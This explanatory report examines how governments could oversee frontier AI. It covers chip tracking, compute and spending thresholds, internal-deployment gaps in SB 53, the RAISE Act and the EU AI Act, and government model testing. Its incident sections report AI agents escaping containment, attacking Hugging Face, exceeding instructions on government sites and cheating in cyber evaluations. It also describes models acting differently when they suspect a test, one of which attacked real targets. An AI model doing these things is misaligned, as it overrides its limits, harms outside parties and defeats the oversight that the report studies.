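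Huang's account of one customer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, illustrates how hard it is to follow a chip after the sale. He has an obvious interest in describing the chain as untraceable, and senators of both parties doubted him. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia tried to check its shipments, but computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

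Nvidia knew who had bought the chips, but someone had to open boxes in another country to learn where they went, and the buyer could refuse. Stopping further sales does not recover the chips already delivered. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add export controls.

Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so the scale of the smuggling is uncertain, but even a small amount could matter. Ten thousand chips, the low end of his figure for training a frontier model, are 1.25% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter. Chips differ in power, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that officials could account for 98% of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

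A developer can also use a chip without owning it. In his opening statement in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An inspector at such a data centre could find every chip in its recorded location. To detect the evasion, officials would need to know who was renting the chips, which the data centre's operator may know but the chips' manufacturer may not.

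Smuggled chips are less useful if they are scattered, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. Distributed training methods are designed to spread one run over many sites despite these slow connections. If they become good enough, they will weaken any rule that depends on the size of a site. Suppose a law requires monitoring for every cluster of more than 1,000 chips. A developer with twelve sites of 900 chips each would have 10,800 chips and no monitored site. The training run might well exceed a compute threshold, which would make hiding it illegal, but officials would have no obvious place to look.

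Barnett treats this as a future danger and suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Each response has drawbacks. For example, monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

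### After the training run

A model can also become more capable after training if it computes for longer each time someone uses it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. SB 1047, a Californian bill with a 10²⁶ threshold that the governor vetoed the same month, would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They add that a developer can have dozens or hundreds of small models work together on one task, and they see no reason to assume that the group is less dangerous than one large model.

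This extra computing is hard to notice. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would perform 4 × 10¹⁶ operations to produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is about two billionths of its training compute, and an H100 could do it in a couple of minutes. Barnett replies that if a model needs a great deal of computing to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and governments would already be monitoring those. This is more reassuring about a criminal with a few chips than about a large company. The company's data centres run models all day for ordinary customers, so officials would have to find out what each model was doing.

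Chip counts also understate how fast the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, is growing. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a more basic limit on control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few, so to contain it a government would have to watch an enormous number of small machines.

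People who download a model can also modify it, usually with far less computing power than any threshold. The Stack reports that under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the example model, that would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. A government therefore has its best chance to act on an open-weight model before its release, while there is only one developer to find.

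### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the size of the company instead of the size of the model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and officials without a technical background can follow it more easily.

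Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like pharmaceuticals. US law often regulates banks as companies because a failure anywhere in a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law can concentrate on each product because a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. An AI company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets. A rule about the properties of models could miss all of these.

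A company-based rule also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, whether it came from a new model or from a change to an old one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of instead applying the law to any model with dangerous capabilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

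The obvious way to evade a spending rule is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking regulators already have tests for common control, and that a split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

That answer is convincing for the largest companies, but a spending rule mostly identifies companies that are already conspicuous. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and officials don't need to count chips to find a company that large. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A company that trained nothing else could stay far below the $1 billion line. The line would also become less effective over time, as compute thresholds do. If chip prices stayed the same and training methods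 became three times as efficient each year, matching the results of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100 million in 2.1 years.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. If there were only a few such firms, a second company-based rule might cover them. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attack, which does not require finding the attacker. A spending rule would also do little to expose a secret government project or a foreign company that files no accounts in the United States. Chip tracking might at least reveal an unfamiliar buyer of 20,000 GPUs.

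Lawmakers can combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small firms from those duties, but also any larger developer that meets only one condition. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would also cover a rich company with an efficient training method and an obscure one with a huge training run, though the regulator would have more companies to supervise. It would still miss a small company with an efficient method, which chip records probably wouldn't reveal either.

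## Learning what happens inside companies

A government that has found a frontier developer still has to learn what the company is doing with its models. This is easiest after a model is released, because customers complain about its mistakes, researchers publish its failures and competitors look for its weaknesses. Officials can then learn a lot even if the company tells them nothing. Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, produces almost none of this evidence.

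*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal versions can also be riskier than released ones. Employees often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because companies trust their staff more than anonymous customers. A company may let such a model read its private code, change experimental code and start training runs. An employee could misuse that access or give the model badly worded instructions.

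Internal models also affect later products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". If a model helps build its successor, its flaws could carry over before any outsider has seen either model. Officials who watched only releases might notice models improving faster, but they would not know why.

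The harm may spread outside the company. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was still being tested, and Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as starting once a system is doing useful work. A law that covers only internal deployment might therefore miss a model that is dangerous during testing.

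### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Congress. They found the same three gaps in all four, though some of the rules are much better than others.

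One gap is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its work. AIREA defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that break the rules would not apply to a model the company never released. The EU Act is broader because it covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to speed up its commercial development could not claim this exception, but they accept that important boundaries remain untested.

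The rules also tend to assume a finished product that someone can assess once or at fixed intervals. An internal model can change every day as engineers train it further, connect it to new tools or copy it for different jobs. Both the US state laws and the EU Code largely let the developer decide which changes are big enough to report. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single score could measure capability and that a company treated any rise below 5% as minor. Twenty rises of 4% would multiply the score by

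1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2,

and none of them would trigger a report. The quarterly summaries that both state laws require might eventually reveal the change, but a change made just after one summary could go unreported for three months.

The remaining gap is information asymmetry. Officials cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The quarterly summaries describe a company's risk assessments but leave out the test results behind them, so the regulator has little to check the conclusions against. In the EU, detailed reports on a model are due when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, officials would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This seems to conflict with their own reading of the Act, under which a company that builds a model into a system and puts that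 system into service, even internally, has in effect placed the model on the market. If that reading is right, the detailed report should be due for internal models too.

### The circular jurisdiction problem

A regulator normally establishes that a company is under its authority, demands information and then judges whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal models it can get stuck at the start:

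1. The regulator may demand information only from a company that the law covers.
2. Whether the law covers a company depends on facts such as how much compute it has used and what its models can do.
3. If the company has released nothing, the regulator has to get those facts from the company, but it may not demand them until it knows that the law covers the company.

This problem is clearest in AIREA, a bill that would let the US Department of Energy request a covered developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than California can request. But officials would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of the law, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

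The problem comes from how lawmakers write these powers, and they can write them differently. A tax office can make people file a return without first proving that they owe money. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach to AI, requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. Officials can also get some of the facts from chip sales or company accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US firms are at the frontier, so regulators should have no trouble identifying obvious ones such as OpenAI.

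For well-known companies, the circle is more of a problem with individual models. A registered developer might have thirty internal models, and officials could not tell from its registration which one could break into other people's computers. Lawmakers could require each developer to list its internal models above some level of compute or capability, with penalties for omissions. Officials would then know what to ask about, but somebody would have to check the list because the company would be writing it.

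### What the laws require

By late 2026 companies had duties under both SB 53 and the EU Act. The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table is based on Kwon and Casper's reading of the three laws and LawAI's account of the EU's incident rule.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Every two years | Developers notify the Commission of the most advanced models |
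| Regular information on internal models | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | High-level safety framework; possibly detailed reports |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
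| Independent check on internal models | No mechanism in the law | No mechanism in the law | Officials can request more documents |

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, concentrate on services for the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. However, the measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would not have to file anything about it under these rules. Compared with SB 53, the measures give officials more power over released services but less information about internal ones.

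Short deadlines achieve little if the incident does not count as reportable. LawAI points out that three of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident" require serious harm to have already happened. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to report it only if someone died or suffered injury as a result. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only when the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a developer can easily persuade itself that it has not.

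The EU's definition has a similar weakness, because lawmakers wrote it for products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. It may therefore not cover hacking into a company's servers. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but neither is legally binding.

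OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office. LawAI calls this lucky, and the details support that. The internal model alone might not have triggered the duty to report, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. OpenAI did not report another incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

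### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies are supposed to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

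After the first year, there is more evidence of trust in companies than of verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in SB 53 for checking companies' statements. LawAI adds that the law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. California's Department of Justice could use its general powers to investigate a suspicious report, but the office that receives the reports has no specific powers to do so. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They consider some basic choices still open, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

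The most prominent public complaint about compliance came from outside government. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a private watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The allegation does not prove a breach, but the Midas Project could make it only because both the promise and the assessments were meant to be public. If a company sent the state a careless quarterly summary, no outsider could notice, because the summaries are confidential.

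California has begun to revise SB 53. Executive Order N-9-26 asks officials to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, even if no one is harmed. It also wants the law to cover every foundation model that a frontier developer builds, because as algorithms improve, some models below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably soon be more capable than today's best. Public data does not show whether the internal model in the Hugging Face attack was above or below the threshold, but LawAI would make the change either way.

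### Who knew about the escape of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a research question found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. As a result, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

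An employee knew of the escape within about 18 minutes, but the public didn't learn of it until Friday 25 September. That day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer, and a few hours later it announced the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had warned the federal agencies involved. Neither Condon nor TechSpot reports that OpenAI told any government about the escape before the public announcement, though it may have done so privately. The US government reviews frontier models, but in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the process as voluntary and its details as unpublished.

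OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone quickly. Because the escape caused no known physical harm, it would be reportable under SB 53 only if it involved deception that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, after the pause had ended. The RAISE Act's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, but it would have set a deadline of 23 September if the incident was reportable. In the EU, it is doubtful that the AI Act covers an unreleased research model or that contacting a chatbot is a serious cybersecurity breach.

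Other governments waited longer for news of earlier incidents. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website with Medicare statistics, but Australian authorities heard about it only in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another incident that the company kept from the public while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself may not always have known promptly. It began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally only in mid-September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

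Governments therefore learned about most of these incidents from OpenAI, when OpenAI decided to tell them. In one partial exception, Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The report slightly weakens Kwon and Casper's claim that internal systems produce no outside signals, since an agent with internet access can leave traces on other people's computers. The claim still holds for models that stay inside the company's network.

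### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Regulators of other dangerous industries monitor companies directly rather than wait for their reports. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector with the same access at OpenAI could have seen the alert on 20 September when the staff did and told the government that evening that the shutdown had failed. Incident reports cannot inform officials that quickly, and they do not show what normal operations look like for comparison.

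Drug companies have to send the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing, when they know least about the risks. An equivalent for AI would be a file that the developer submits before a large training run and updates as results come in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes some way towards this idea, saying that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It also warns that such documents will be harder to make rigorous than those for nuclear power or aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Many kinds of model behaviour also have no established safe limit comparable to a reactor's maximum safe temperature.

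OpenAI is already trying out a private version of the resident inspector. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models and safeguards. It includes a secure space on site, discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and terms for publication. This should reveal much more than a quarterly summary. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and no law obliges it to continue if the findings become embarrassing. A public inspector would have a right to be there and could report to officials with the power to act.

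Interviews with staff can uncover concerns that never appear in a document, such as a sense that a training run looks wrong. Employees also need less courage to answer an inspector's questions than to blow the whistle, because the inspector starts the conversation. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to see the failed shutdown might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. They add that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and understand that it matters legally, which is difficult when the law is unclear about what counts as an incident.

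LawAI proposes giving California's Office of Emergency Services the power to compel records and testimony, examine a developer's systems with the help of outside experts and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Unlike resident inspectors, these investigators would normally arrive after an incident had begun, so they would do more to prevent the next one than to stop the current one. They would also intrude much less on a company that had no incidents.

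### Secrets, leaks and cost

Companies have good reasons to worry about inspection. An inspector might learn a training method that gives a developer a lead of several months, and later work for a competitor. An agency that kept copies of a model's weights would be an obvious target for spies. Sharing information about a weakness more widely, as LawAI recommends, would help other developers fix the same weakness, but the information could then leak from more places.

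On-site inspection reduces these risks because officials can examine a model without taking a copy. They can also delay publishing details that would help an attacker, and the law can bar inspectors from joining a rival for a time after they leave the job. OpenAI's pilot includes a secure on-site space, cooling-off periods and delays for responsible disclosure, so at least one developer thinks outsiders can look inside without unacceptable risk. But OpenAI has accepted these assessors, and it might not trust a government's.

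Demanding information can also discourage companies from collecting it. SB 53 makes developers summarise any assessments of internal use they conduct, so a company can tell the state less by assessing less thoroughly. LawAI would require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also suggests a "safe harbour" for the EU, like the one in aviation, which would protect companies from sanctions over incidents they report. This would probably bring in more reports, but a government that forgave every reported incident would lose one of its ways of punishing carelessness. It could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports of incidents that caused no serious harm.

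Paying inspectors would cost little by the industry's standards. If a government placed ten inspectors in each of ten companies and paid each inspector $500,000 a year, the total would be $50 million a year, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Companies' engineers would also have to spend time answering questions, and some training runs would have to wait. The government would need to find 100 people who could understand what they were looking at, and it would be competing with the companies to hire them.

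## Testing models, and the staff and money it takes

An inspector can read an AI company's logs and question its engineers, but that won't reveal how dangerous a new model is if the engineers don't know themselves. Someone has to evaluate the model, which means running structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves. In Britain, UK AISI does this. In the United States, the job belongs to CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that was renamed CAISSI in 2026. In the EU, it belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

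### How a government evaluation works

Evaluators first need access to the model. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can demand it, so both depend on the companies' consent. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, but companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. Access can also vary within a government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use Mythos weeks after its release.

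The type of access evaluators have also affects what they can measure. The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures the safeguards as much as the model's abilities. Evaluators who want to measure ability need a version with the safeguards switched off. For some tests they need the weights, which means running the model on their own computers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger CAISI, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 10,000 or more needed to train a frontier model. But the cluster would have to withstand attacks by foreign states, and according to the proposal, no existing data centre is secure enough.

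Evaluators next choose a threat. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Evaluators have to narrow such broad threats to something they can test, such as whether a model working alone could take over a company's research network. The choice limits what they can learn, since a model that fails every hacking test may still be able to explain how to make anthrax.

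The next step is to build the test. UK AISI used to adapt public puzzles in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore began building its own "cyber ranges", simulated networks with realistic layouts and defences.

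Evaluators then try to get the model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. A model usually does better with more computing and with better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changes a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Getting past safeguards also takes persistence. The institute's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

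To interpret a result, evaluators compare it with a standard of danger, which is often the company's own. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets this standard if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at this level. An unclear test result leads to precautions if the rule requires them unless the company can rule out danger, but not if the rule requires proof of danger first.

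Finally, evaluators give advice. According to a UK government factsheet, UK AISI passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence scientists. But companies don't have to take advice from UK AISI or CAISI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government has to listen to CAISI either.

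### A five-month test, beaten at the first attempt

UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy deliberately left none.

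Each model started on one computer connected to the network, with no login details. It had to gain control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password. UK AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.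 Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

No model had finished The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates a small and weakly defended company, until April. Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI calls the change since then a rapid advance.

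The institute lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The most awkward problem was an error in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

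The router error and the missing defenders weaken the result most, because either could have decided whether the models succeeded. Other differences probably made the task harder than a real attack. Many companies have old machines they have forgotten about and employees who can be tricked, and a criminal could give the model a larger budget or help it when it got stuck. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-defended network that nobody is watching, but it does not show how likely they would be to break into a particular hospital. UK AISI judges that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

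UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the test results became public two weeks after that.

### What success and failure prove

If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, even if it fails on later attempts. But evaluators have to check that the success was genuine. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking takes a lot of staff time. IFP says evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it merely guessed until something worked.

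A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of computing power, had poor tools, refused the task, underperformed on purpose or failed by chance. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, an evaluator who could afford only three attempts would have had about a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing it fail every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved the Zero Energy range, yet it had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face in July. It had a lot of help in that attack, but an official who knew only its score on the range would have underestimated what it could contribute to. The choice of test also matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in one of Irregular's test suites.

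Tests of safety, where the hope is that something bad never happens, have a similar problem. Suppose evaluators run 300 independent trials and see no bad outcome. If the true chance of a bad outcome is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

This is the 95% upper bound. If *p* were above 1%, evaluators would see 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that *p* is lower. But the tests cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad outcomes a day if people used the model a million times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

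The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower it to one bad outcome a day at a million daily uses, evaluators would need about three million trials with no bad outcome. If each cost $168, like a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the total would be about $500 million. Most safety tests are much cheaper than a 15-hour hacking attempt, but testing still cannot make evaluators nearly certain about rare events.

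Real trials are rarely fully independent either. If evaluators ask 30 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials. The upper bound is then close to 10%. Criminals also look for inputs that cause failures and share the ones they find, so failures can be more common in use than in tests.

### Models that suspect a test

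These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model was sure of it, and it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion, but evaluators can't assume that it would have.

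Suppose the same share held across 300 clean trials. Excluding every trial in which the model suspected a test would leave only 12, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 22%. This count is pessimistic, but it shows how much of the evidence depends on assuming that suspicion does not change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counts only cases where awareness of a test seems to have affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness makes the model behave. The complaint is reasonable, because whether a 43% rate undermines the audits depends on the size of that effect.

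It's hard to hide a test from a capable model. In April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may think that no real person will suffer. In July 2026 UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They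 found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could harm real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because it may be behaving well only for the evaluators.

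The incident also shows that testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and in October it described other security changes and work it still had to do.

### Three institutions compared

The main US figures come from an Associated Press story of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and from Transformer. The British staff figure comes from The Star. The AI Act sets out the EU office's powers.

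| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million, implied by comparisons with CAISI | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Fewer than about 33, implied by a comparison with UK AISI | About 100 | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies |
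| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, sometimes before release and with safeguards off | Can require access to general-purpose models the Act covers |

The Associated Press says CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The figures differ mainly because Transformer adds $5 million from a loan to the $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. The loan, $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

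Both are reasonable ways to count. The larger figure is what CAISI had available in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The smaller one better reflects its regular funding now that those two years are over. Both also give similar estimates of British funding, at $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The Star's figure of £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing for UK AISI must therefore cover several years.

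The EU office's staff figure, which the Commission gave in 2025, includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical staff, so it does not mean that the EU has more evaluators than Britain. The office stands apart because, since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing it access to a model. But access is useful only if the office's staff or contractors can test the model well.

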